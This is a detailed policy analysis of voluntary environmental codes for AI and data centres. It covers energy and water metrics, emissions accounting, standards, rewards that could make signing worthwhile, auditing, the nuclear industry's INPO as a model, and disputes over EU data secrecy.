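- Operators would have to explain the trade-offs behind their PUE and WUE, including upgrades to buildings and equipment and the choice of cooling system.
- Minimum standards would go beyond a threshold for each ratio. They would include a common baseline for judging improvements, a breakdown of water sources, and information on local water stress and seasonal demand.
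- The European Commission would track the ratios over time, give outsiders access to the data, and look for signs that savings were shrinking or that growth was cancelling them out.

Of the three proposed remedies, tracking would strengthen the paper's case most, because it would produce the evidence the argument lacks. Explanations of trade-offs are harder to check, since an operator can nearly always give a plausible reason for its choice of cooling. All three remedies concern data centres, so they would not reveal how efficiently a developer's models use computing power.

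The drafters of a code could fix the main problem more simply by asking signatories to publish, beside their PUE, the two numbers used to calculate it, which are the site's total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment. Any signatory that reports the ratio already has both numbers.

### Water

WUE has the same weakness as PUE, because the ratio can improve while total use rises. At 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour, computing equipment that uses 100 GWh a year requires 58 million litres of water. If the ratio improves by 31%, to 0.4 litres, but the equipment's electricity use grows to 300 GWh, water use more than doubles to 120 million litres.

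An operator can also improve one ratio while worsening the other. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity but consumes more water than some alternatives. Google's average PUE is 1.09, far better than the EU average of 1.36, but Google consumes 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, about twice the EU average. Differences in climate and definitions may explain part of that gap. Still, a code that limited only PUE would give operators a reason to use more water.

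A promise about water use should specify whether it covers withdrawal or consumption, because the two can differ. Google, for example, returns about a fifth of the water it withdraws and consumes the rest. The promise should also specify the water's source and location, since using a million litres of drinking water in a drought does more harm than using a million litres of treated wastewater in a wet region. A company-wide average doesn't show which of these a site used.

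### Three ways to count emissions

Consider a data centre that uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) every hour of the day, on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm on the same grid. The farm generates 300 MWh an hour for eight hours a day, so over a full day it generates exactly as much electricity as the data centre uses.

| Method | Electricity counted as clean | Emissions per day |
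|---|---|---|
| By location | None, beyond the clean power in the grid's own mix | 960 tonnes |
| By yearly contracts | 100% | 0 |
| Hour by hour | 33% | 640 tonnes |

Counting by yearly contracts leaves out all 640 tonnes emitted in the hours when the solar farm is idle. The choice of method also affects figures for single requests. Google used its market-based figure of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour to calculate the 0.03 grams for its median prompt. With its location-based figure of 345 grams, the same prompt would come to about 0.09 grams.

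Judging companies only by location-based figures would give them less reason to pay for new clean power. These figures give the data centre's owner almost no credit for the solar farm, even if the farm would not exist without the owner's contract.

Location-based estimates can also vary widely. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, which records a workshop held in 2025, says Harvard research attributed more than 52 million tonnes of emissions a year to 403 hyperscale centres in the United States and found their electricity 52% more carbon-intensive than the national average. The Harvard study of November 2026 gives 25.7 million tonnes for the same number of centres. That works out at about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, below the 384 grams that Garland and Heneghan list for the country as a whole. The 384 grams also includes life-cycle emissions, but that can't account for a change from 52%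 above the national average to below it. A code should specify whose grid figures signatories must use, or two honest companies could report very different emissions for the same site.

Hourly counting comes closest to describing the electricity a data centre relies on. But it doesn't show whether a contract added any clean power, since a company could score 100% by buying from a 50-year-old hydroelectric dam. Smaller operators may also struggle to get hourly data from their suppliers. Under a sensible code, companies would report location-based and hourly figures side by side, along with the year each contracted power station opened.

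### What the existing standards cover

The Antalya pledge relies on international standards. The most relevant is ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), known as L.1801. The European equivalent, ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), has the same technical content. Both use life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from mining and manufacture to use and disposal.

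The standard would remove much of the confusion over energy per request. Anyone who follows it must state the boundary, the data sources and the unit of comparison, and must report training and inference separately. For text, a suggested unit is a set number of prompt tokens, generated tokens and "thinking" tokens, so a developer could not treat a short reply as equivalent to a long piece of reasoning.

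It has four gaps that matter for a code:

- **Water is optional.** Climate change is the only impact that an assessment has to include.
- **It prefers market-based emissions.** ETSI describes them as giving the most accurate results when the data are available, so a developer with enough yearly contracts could follow the standard and report almost no emissions from electricity.
- **The cost of training depends on a forecast.** Developers divide a base model's training impact by its expected use. A training run of 50 GWh adds 0.5 Wh to each request if the developer expects 100 billion requests, but only 0.1 Wh if it expects 500 billion.
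- **It assesses AI systems and not companies.** A signatory could publish a flawless assessment of one model without revealing whether its total emissions had doubled.

For company totals, ETSI refers readers to other standards, such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. A separate ITU standard for the world, country and city levels, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, is still under study. Most of the members that ITU lists as supporting L.1801 are telecoms companies and equipment makers, such as China Telecom, Nokia and Orange. The list includes no leading AI developer, so it is uncertain how many AI developers will adopt L.1801.

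The Green Software Foundation, which publishes standards for measuring software's emissions, has a method called Software Carbon Intensity that measures the carbon emitted per unit of work a program does. The foundation has proposed an extension for AI that covers choices about a model's design, efficiency and deployment. The method could help engineers compare two versions of a product, but like Amazon's intensity goals, it measures a rate, which can fall while total emissions rise.

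The AI Energy Score gives models star ratings for energy use on set tasks. It runs each model on the same type of Nvidia chip, which makes the comparison fair, but it focuses on the chip's energy use and leaves out idle machines and cooling. It also processes one request at a time, while commercial services process many together and use less energy on each. Such choices can change the result a great deal. Elsworth and colleagues found that two ways of measuring the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. A buyer can use the ratings to choose between models, but not to check whether a developer kept a promise about the service it runs.

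### Turning a vague clause into a checkable one

One of the examples in the Antalya pledge's first action is "increasing the share" of AI and data-centre infrastructure that runs on zero- and low-emission energy. A checkable version might read:

> By the end of 2030, the signatory will cut its unmatched electricity use for AI computing to 30% below its 2026 level of 1,000 GWh. Electricity use is unmatched if zero- or low-emission generation on the same grid does not match it in the same hour. The total includes training, inference, idle servers and cooling at every data centre the signatory owns or rents. The signatory will demonstrate the cut with electricity meter readings and hourly generation records.

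The numbers are only illustrative, but each part of the sentence closes a loophole:

| Part | Wording | What a signatory could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unmatched electricity, 30% lower | Raise its clean share while using more fossil power |
| Boundary | Training, inference, idle servers and cooling, at owned and rented sites | Move its computing to a landlord's building |
| Baseline | 1,000 GWh in 2026 | Choose a bad year, or claim credit for cuts made before it signed |
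| Date | End of 2030 | Postpone action indefinitely |
| Data source | Meters and hourly records | Rely on its own estimates |

Suppose the signatory used 2,000 GWh in 2026 and matched half of it, then uses 6,000 GWh in 2030. Under the rewritten clause, it may leave only 700 GWh unmatched, so it has to match 88% of its electricity, whereas 51% would be enough under the Antalya wording.

The new clause still needs a definition of "low-emission", such as a limit in grams per kilowatt-hour. A developer that rents would need leases that guarantee it meter readings. A young company that used 10 GWh in 2026 and expects to use a hundred times as much by 2030 would find it hard to sign, even if it planned to use clean electricity.

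Such a company could accept a different kind of promise: "By 30 April each year, the signatory will publish the metered electricity used for its AI computing in the previous calendar year at every data centre it owns or rents, with separate totals for training and inference." This promise sets no limit on growth, but anyone could check on 1 May whether the company had published the figures.

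## Which rewards make signing worthwhile?

A company takes a bigger risk when it signs a clause that anyone can check, because outsiders can see when it fails to comply. Companies therefore need a larger reward for signing a more precise code.

A useful reward must be worth more to the company than compliance costs, go only to signatories, and be possible to take away. In the earlier example of ten companies facing a possible law, a reward had to be worth more than 31 and go only to signatories to keep all ten in the code. But even a reward of 35 would fail if a company received it on signing and could keep it whatever happened, because the company could sign and then do nothing. Britain's energy-tax discount went only to participants, and they could lose it, although the targets were easy.

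### Easier compliance with the AI Act

Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not join the Antalya pledge at its launch, but all three have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many different tasks. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet the duties the AI Act already imposes on these subjects.

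Signing changes how the regulator treats a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, when a company has signed, officials focus on checking whether it follows the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

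Signatories also got a year of leniency from August 2025. If they had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would treat them as acting in good faith. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties with fines, so a company that signs now benefits less than one that signed at the start.

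The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Alibaba, which endorsed the Antalya pledge, and Meta are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

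The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. If so, signing places very little extra burden on a developer, which has to obey the law anyway, and a modest reward is enough. Meta evidently expected a heavier burden. The disagreement matters for an environmental code because such a code would be pointless if it required nothing beyond the law.

Signatories can also easily lose the reward. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, and officials can still act against a signatory because following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies can withdraw from the code at any time, but their legal duties remain. A developer that left a purely voluntary environmental code would have no such duties.

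### What the form asks about energy, and who sees the answers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) includes a standard form that developers can use to document each model. Its energy section has fields for the electricity used in training, in megawatt-hours, and for a short description of how the developer measured or estimated it.

The form's only entry for inference is the number of basic arithmetic operations a model uses on a benchmark task. Two developers could report the same number and use very different amounts of electricity, because one has older chips or leaves more machines idle. Customers often run a model on their own hardware, where the developer can't know how much electricity they use. That is a reasonable defence of counting operations instead, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that the developer runs itself.

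A developer may write "N/A" for training energy if it can't estimate the figure because a computing or hardware supplier has withheld critical information, but it must disclose what kind of information is missing. This exception suits developers that rent computing. A large developer could avoid relying on it by requiring meter readings in its lease, but the form gives it little reason to.

The public doesn't automatically see any of these answers, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing them. The AI Office and national authorities can obtain them on request, but they must state a legal basis and a purpose, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and protect trade secrets under Article 78 of the Act. Under the form, companies that build products on a model get other technical details but have no right to the energy entries.

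Developers have a commercial reason to keep the environmental impact of a single training run secret, but a yearly total for all training would reveal much less about any one model. While the figures stay confidential, they can't help a developer with an efficient model win customers or hurt a developer with a wasteful one.

### Could the same reward support an environmental code?

The EU code saves companies part of the cost of proving that they obey the law. Suppose a developer would spend 10 proving this in its own way and 4 by following the code. Signing saves it 6, which is enough if the code requires nothing extra, but far too little if the code also includes environmental promises that cost 40. The saving on energy alone would be even smaller, because the Act requires developers to document a model's energy use but not to reduce it. If proving that they have documented it costs 1,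 no code can save them more than 1.

The same arrangement could work better for measurement. Under the Act, the Commission can set rules for how developers calculate energy use. Where no such rules exist, developers describe their own methods on the form. A code could supply a good method, one that counts abandoned training runs and idle machines, and officials could treat any developer who used it as having met the duty. Developers would gain certainty for little extra work, because they have to produce a figure anyway. They would need a further reward to publish it.

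Making fewer checks under the Act's safety chapter on developers that cut their emissions would be a bad way to provide that reward. The checks exist to catch dangerous models, and officials cannot tell from a developer's electricity contracts whether its model is safe.

A code that promised actual reductions would need to be backed by a law that requires them. The EU's planned minimum standards for data centres may provide such a law for operators, but not for developers.

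### Public contracts

Governments buy a lot of computing, so they can reward good conduct by choosing whom to buy from. The EU's criteria for "green" public purchasing of data-centre services, which public bodies can choose whether to use, already draw on its data-centre code of conduct, according to the Uptime Institute's *Critical role for Europe's data center code of conduct* (2024). Private customers can do something similar. Acton, Booth and Paci (2025), who compiled a recent edition of the code's list of practices, suggest that buyers ask suppliers which ones a data centre has adopted.

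The value of this reward depends on how much a company sells to governments. If compliance costs €40 million and the company earns a 20% profit on public contracts, it has to win €200 million of contracts that it would otherwise have lost to break even. A large cloud company could plausibly do that. A developer that sells mostly to consumers would need another reason to sign.

Reserving public contracts for signatories is difficult. Under EU purchasing law, public bodies must generally accept equivalent evidence from a bidder that lacks a particular label. Any conditions they set must also concern the contract itself. A ministry can require its files to be stored in an efficient data centre, but it generally can't reject a bidder because of emissions from the bidder's other sites. Public contracts therefore work much better as a reward for promises about particular buildings or services than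 for promises about a company's total emissions.

A contract can include penalties, which most codes lack. A ministry could require yearly meter readings and pay less if the supplier missed its target. A threat to cancel the contract would be less believable, because moving a government's systems to another supplier can take years.

### Green finance

The EU Taxonomy defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable. It affects what companies report to investors and which projects qualify for "green" financing. Its criteria for data centres have relied on 106 of the 163 practices in the EU code of conduct, according to the Uptime Institute's *EU maturity model set to replace Code of Conduct* (2025).

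The prospect of green finance led officials to add outside checks, which the code itself had lacked since 2008. The Joint Research Centre (2023) acknowledged that the lack of such checks made the financial criteria hard to apply. The Joint Research Centre's *Assessment Framework for Data Centres in the Context of Activity 8.1* (2023) therefore rewrote the code's recommendations as requirements that an auditor could verify. Independent auditors have to check the practices at least every three years.

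An advisory group on sustainable finance later proposed dropping the code of conduct in favour of a technical standard that rates data centres from 1 to 5, with only the top level qualifying for most practices. The Uptime Institute reports one auditor's worry that this would make audits more complicated and expensive. A draft that the European Commission drew up in March 2026 instead gave data centres three ways to qualify:

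- reach level 5 under that standard;
- adopt all the relevant "expected practices" in the EU code, with an independent audit at least every three years;
- score in one of the top classes for both PUE and WUE under the EU's new rating scheme.

The draft put the number of top classes, three, in brackets, which suggests that officials had not settled it. The option based on the code was also flexible, because an operator could leave out a practice due to "physical, logistical, planning or other constraints" if it explained why. Much would therefore depend on how sceptical the auditor was. Under the PUE and WUE option, an operator can improve both ratios while using more electricity and water in total, a weakness that Onitiu and colleagues describe. This option also depends on ratings that don't exist yet. The law firm Linklaters expects the first ones in August 2027.

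The Commission adopted its revised criteria on 26 November 2026, and they now go to the European Parliament and the Council for scrutiny (The Brussels Times, *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for scrutiny*, 2026). The adopted criteria may differ from the draft. The €1.2 trillion in the article's title is the amount companies have invested since 2021 in activities that meet the Taxonomy's criteria. It shows that companies use the classification, but not that they invested more or borrowed more cheaply because of it.

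The financial gain may well be small. Suppose an operator borrows €1 billion for ten years, and green status lowers its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save €1 million a year, or €10 million in total. That would pay for audits and paperwork, but not for a €20 million refit of the cooling system, unless the refit also cut the electricity bill.

None of the three options in the draft requires a company to sign the code. An operator that adopts the practices and passes an audit qualifies without signing, and participants in the code still need an audit to qualify. This is sensible environmental policy because it rewards what operators do, but it gives them little reason to sign. An operator could lose its green status at each audit, though whether a lender could then raise the interest rate depends on the terms of the loan.

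### A faster connection to the grid

An operator that has bought its chips but can't get electricity for them is losing money every day. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and the start-up Emerald AI launched a coalition in September 2026 to offer utilities a trade. Data centres that can reliably reduce their demand when electricity is scarce would get connected sooner, and might avoid paying for some grid upgrades. They could reduce demand by pausing or moving AI computing jobs, or by switching to batteries or nearby generators.

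The AI Energy Management Alliance has 20 members, including Anthropic, the utilities National Grid and AES, and power producers such as Constellation and RWE. It revives a group founded in 2014 that had become largely inactive. Google has agreements with utilities across the United States that commit 1 gigawatt of demand it can reduce. This is a substantial commitment, since the company's worldwide electricity use averaged about 5 gigawatts in 2025.

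An early connection could be worth much more to a data centre than the computing it gives up to get one. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts all year and agrees to halve its demand for 100 hours a year. Each year it gives up 5,000 of its 876,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.6% of its computing. Over 20 years this adds up to about 11% of one year's computing. If the agreement gets the site connected a year earlier, the operator gains a whole year's computing. The calculation leaves out the cost of batteries and software, but they would have to be very expensive to make the trade a bad one.

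The same example shows that flexibility alone does little for the environment. Even if the operator never made up the lost work, the site's electricity use would fall by only 0.6%. If the site kept running on diesel or gas generators during those hours, its emissions could rise. Flexible demand could help indirectly by reducing the need for power stations that run only at peak times, but it does not limit the site's electricity use during the other 8,660 hours of the year.

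A utility or regulator could ask for more in return for a fast connection. Suppose clean power that matches the site's demand hour by hour costs $10 more per megawatt-hour than ordinary power, or about $8.8 million more a year. If a year's head start earns the operator $200 million, that gain would cover the extra cost for more than 20 years, ignoring interest. No other reward discussed here seems large enough to cover a promise of that size.

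Faster connection is also easy to reserve for data centres that earn it, because utilities decide the order in which they connect new customers. But if every data centre in the queue qualified, none would move ahead of the others, and they would connect sooner only to the extent that their flexibility freed up grid capacity.

A grid connection is the hardest reward to take back, because a utility would hesitate to disconnect a running data centre, especially if hospitals or banks depend on it. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that facilities should qualify only if their ability to reduce demand is "verifiable and enforceable". The connection agreement could let the grid operator limit the site's power remotely, or charge a high price for each megawatt-hour used during a promised reduction. If the company had promised new clean power, the agreement could make part of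 the connection temporary until the company showed that the new supply was running.

Most of this is still a proposal. In June 2026 federal regulators told regional grid operators to examine new options for connecting large, flexible users, but did not require them to offer faster connections. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. When the law requires this flexibility of all such users, a company can no longer earn a faster connection by promising it.

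The European Commission is preparing a voluntary agreement to speed up data centre construction, and aims to triple capacity within five to seven years. A leaked draft would not force new green commitments on companies, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). If companies can expand faster without making such commitments, the EU will have given away the most valuable reward it could have offered for them.

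### Would users choose a greener model?

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested whether people would choose a more efficient AI model if they could see how much energy it used. They analysed answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online platform. Each participant chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A randomly selected group also saw energy labels, similar to the EU's for household appliances, that rated the five-star model F and the three-star model B.

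Among people who saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy label. The label had a larger effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes, but those attitudes made no detectable difference among people who did not see it. People who care about the environment apparently need the information before they can act on it.

Both models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but people who chose the "efficient" one were less satisfied (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, because people experienced worse quality when they expected it.

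That explanation is plausible but not certain. Participants were randomly assigned to see the label or not, but they chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who chose the three-star model may be harder to please, for example. The researchers could have tested this by assigning the models at random and telling people which one they had.

The researchers also checked whether a green choice made people feel entitled to use AI more. Both groups wrote a similar number of prompts of similar length, but the test had little statistical power, so it would probably have missed a modest difference.

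A label would probably have a weaker effect in everyday use than in the experiment, as Klesel and Messer themselves expect. Nothing important to participants depended on the answers, and the gap between B and F was wide. Participants also chose between two models with the same brand name, whereas a code would have to affect choices between competing companies.

Such a label has mixed effects for developers. A developer that offers both a large and a small model for the same monthly subscription saves money whenever a user picks the small one, but its users may also think less of its product. A developer whose best model earned an F would have good reason not to sign a code that required labels. The EU's appliance label avoids this problem because it is compulsory.

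### Business customers

The best evidence so far suggests that businesses using AI do little about its environmental impact, although large business customers might be expected to care more than individual users, as they did with ISO 14001. For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at ten organisations in the Netherlands that used AI, including banks, consultancies and small data-science firms. All 11 knew that AI had environmental costs. But nine named efficiency as a main reason for adopting it, only one said their organisation monitored AI's carbon footprint, and six reported doing nothing to reduce its impact.

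Some of the answers show why. One interviewee had no budget for the subject. Another said that the IT staff wanted to do better but didn't know how, while the sustainability staff knew what to do but couldn't put it into practice. At one company, a manager responsible for sustainable IT disagreed with the AI board, which had looked at the environmental impact and judged it very small.

Five interviewees complained that large technology companies were not open about the impact of their AI or did not take responsibility for it. "It is hidden for you as well," said one founder. Customers need to be able to compare suppliers' impacts before they can reward the cleaner one. Disclosure under a code might create some of the demand for cleaner suppliers that would make signing worthwhile, although the first company to disclose would bear the cost before that demand appeared.

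The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts and those of the consultancy Accenture. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, just before the AI Act came into force, so the Act unsurprisingly had almost no influence. An EU law on corporate sustainability reporting had more effect, and six interviewees said their organisations complied with it. Companies that have to report their suppliers' emissions need figures from those suppliers, so a developer that could provide good ones would have an advantage. But the EU has been simplifying the reporting rules, which may reduce the number of customers who ask for these figures.

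### Investors, staff and neighbours

Shareholders have so far had little success in pressing for disclosure, and their proposals at Google's parent company, Alphabet, failed. Alphabet's founders hold about half the votes through special shares, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, so outside investors can't win a vote at either company without the founders' support. A failed proposal can still embarrass management, and investors can sell their shares. But investors are more likely to respond to a company's emissions and profits than to whether it has signed a particular code.

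Employees may have more influence, because AI companies compete hard for skilled staff. Amazon announced its Climate Pledge in September 2019, a day before employees walked out to demand stronger climate policies. The timing suggests that staff pressure played some part, though Amazon must already have been preparing the pledge for some time. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, argue that even a commitment made mainly for marketing can give employees something to point to when they ask for changes. They also consider commitments by a whole sector more promising than those by single companies. They do not test these claims, and they acknowledge the danger of greenwashing. If they are right, employees do more to make a company keep a commitment than to make it sign one, and managers who foresee that pressure might decide not to sign.

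Neighbours can block a data centre, and they have become more worried. In a poll published in September 2026 and cited by Harder, 84% of Americans were concerned about data centres' effect on local electricity prices. More than half were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Most Democrats (79%) and Republicans (76%) supported requiring data centre developers to pay for grid upgrades.

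This pressure is strong, but a company can't easily escape it by signing a code. Residents worry about their own bills and water supply, and a global pledge offers no assurance on either. New York's one-year ban on building large data centres also makes no exception for companies that have signed a code. If one company's good conduct calms the public, its competitors benefit too.

Local authorities could make approval depend on specific promises instead. A permit might set a yearly limit on water use and require the operator to publish its meter readings, with fines for breaking either condition. The operator would get a valuable permit in return for its promises, and the town would keep some power over the site after construction. A code could help by providing standard wording for these conditions, since a small town has few lawyers and may be negotiating with one of the largest companies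 in the world.

### The rewards compared

| Reward | Is it worth more than compliance costs? | Do only signatories get it? | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier compliance with the AI Act | Yes for a code that adds little to the law; no for costly environmental promises | Yes | Yes, by closer scrutiny |
| Public contracts | Depends on sales to governments | Rarely; bidders can usually offer equivalent proof | Yes, if the contract includes penalties |
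| Green finance | Probably only for cheap measures | No; it depends on practices or ratings | At each audit, subject to the loan's terms |
| Faster grid connection | Probably, even for expensive promises | Yes, if utilities reserve it for them | Only if the connection agreement allows limits or charges |
| Individual users | Uncertain; labels change choices but may lower satisfaction | Only if the code controls the label | Yes, by changing the label |
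| Business customers | Little sign of it so far | No, unless customers ask for a signature | Yes, by changing supplier |
| Investors | Little sign of it so far | No | Yes, by selling shares, but with uncertain effect |
| Staff | Unknown | Partly | Yes, through protests or resignations |
| Local approval | Often, since refusal stops the project | Only if authorities tie approval to the promise | Hard after construction, except through permit conditions |

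## Who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks its word?

A utility or government can take back a reward only if someone shows that the company broke its promise. In a complete system, companies report their figures and an outside auditor checks them. The code's managers then publish each company's results, warn those that fall short, expel those that don't improve, and refer serious cases to a regulator.

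| Step | A scheme that got this far | A scheme that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | EU data-centre code: yearly reports | Antalya pledge: collective review only |
| Outside audit | Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, for 2022 | EU data-centre code, in its ordinary form |
| Publication by company | Pact's register of who held a certificate | EU data-centre code: site data stay confidential |
| Warning and expulsion | EU data-centre code: loss of participant status | Responsible Care's early years: a power it never used |
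| Referral to a regulator | US nuclear industry | Almost every other code |

Most voluntary codes do not publish results that outsiders could use to judge each company. The Pact's register showed who held a certificate but not how much electricity or water they used. The Antalya pledge does not go even that far, although COP31 says it wants AI to be "transparently measured".

### Why members rarely expel anyone

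Many codes threaten to expel violators, but the ten-company example used earlier shows why the threat is weak. When all ten companies sign, an honest signatory expects to pay 46. A company that signs and does nothing expects to pay only 10, because the chance of a law stays at 10% as long as outsiders believe it is complying. If the other nine expel it, the chance of a law rises to 15% and the cheat expects to pay 15. Expulsion therefore costs it 5, much less than the 36 it saved by cheating. Expulsion also costs each of the nine honest companies 3, or 27 in total, so they have good reason to ignore the cheating.

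A fine doesn't have this flaw, but it has to be large. If audits catch one cheat in four, a fine must exceed 144 to deter a company that saves 36 by cheating. Companies could pay a deposit when they sign and get it back after a clean audit, so the code's managers wouldn't have to sue for the money. Denmark's tax refunds, which companies had to repay if they broke their agreements, worked similarly.

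It also matters who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo had auditors assigned to some factories at random and paid from a central pool, while other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. An AI code could still copy all of these changes cheaply by collecting a fee from every signatory and assigning the auditors itself.

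### How the nuclear industry polices itself

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of how the industry changed, sums up their position.

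The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other nuclear companies for that inspection only. Each team spent two weeks on site and another three or four weeks on preparation and review.

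INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at the dinner afterwards. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

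Grades also affected insurance. The industry's mutual insurer could look at them in INPO's office, though it couldn't take copies, and it charged sites with top grades less. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none ever tried. Devanney adds in *Why is INPO far more effective* that under American liability law the plants effectively insure one another, so each company has money at stake in the others' safety.

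INPO gained this authority over time. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives strengthened it after a review. Its best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

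People disagree about what makes the system work. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives' involvement and tough, private peer review, rather than federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. This is good evidence that the grades get executives' attention. But at Peach Bottom, INPO pressed for changes for more than two years before the regulator closed the plant. INPO probably did more than the NRC to remove the managers, but it could do so only because the plant needed the NRC's permission to restart.

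When political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, electric utilities followed their own voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected, so it belonged to one of the best self-policing systems while relying, for coal ash, on a voluntary plan with no federal regulator behind it.

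Nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every plant was a member, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also questioned whether an inspector that the industry pays can be impartial.

The system has since become lighter for good performers. INPO's own chapter in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, describes three levels of monitoring, with weak plants getting the most attention. INPO still grades sites from 1 to 5. If a member doesn't comply, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the member's chief executive, then with the company's board, or calls the company before INPO's board.

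### What carries over to AI

An AI code could copy the yearly meeting of chief executives almost unchanged, since so few companies dominate the market. It could also follow the oil spill commission's advice to keep the inspector separate from the industry's lobby group. Oil companies didn't take that advice when they set up their Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 inside the American Petroleum Institute, the lobby group the commission had warned about.

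Energy use would be much easier to check than nuclear safety. An auditor can compare a company's report with its electricity bills in days, while inspectors need weeks to judge whether control-room staff have good habits. Peer inspection would be harder than in the nuclear industry, where most utilities served separate regions and had little to hide from one another. Google would not want Microsoft's engineers inside its data centres for two weeks. Companies are wary of other visitors too. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Microsoft denies the UN Special Rapporteur access to their data centre facility* complains that Microsoft turned away a UN expert in Dublin.

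The main difference between nuclear operators and AI developers is that AI developers do not share the consequences of a rival's poor performance. If one developer's emissions double, its rivals lose nothing, so they have no reason to press it to improve. INPO can keep its grades from the public because the executives who see them all want the worst plant fixed. An AI code with secret ratings would put neither peer pressure nor public pressure on companies, though they may cite INPO as proof that confidential ratings work.

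One company's bad conduct is more likely to hurt the others when it affects water or electricity bills than when it affects carbon emissions. A single notorious data centre can turn a state against the industry, as New York's one-year ban suggests. Peer pressure might therefore work better on a company that drains a town's reservoir than on one that misses its carbon target.

An AI developer also doesn't need anything like a nuclear operating licence. The nearest equivalents are a data centre's building permit and grid connection, and neither gives anyone power over how a model is designed.

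### The dispute over secrecy

Since 2024, operators of EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use to a European database. The public sees only national and EU totals. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires officials to keep each site's figures confidential.

That clause came from the industry. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* on 17 April that the Commission's first draft had said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then each proposed the same new article, which would also block freedom-of-information requests. The Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Guardian's report on the findings, published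 the same day and reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*, quotes a senior official's email saying that the Commission had so far refused every request for the data.

Microsoft gave its reasons in its 2024 submission, which Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* quotes. It said competitors would learn from each site's electricity and data traffic figures where demand was growing and where to invest. Attackers would learn from a site's bandwidth how much traffic they needed to overwhelm it, and could use figures on its activity to choose targets. Some sites also hold government data at secret locations.

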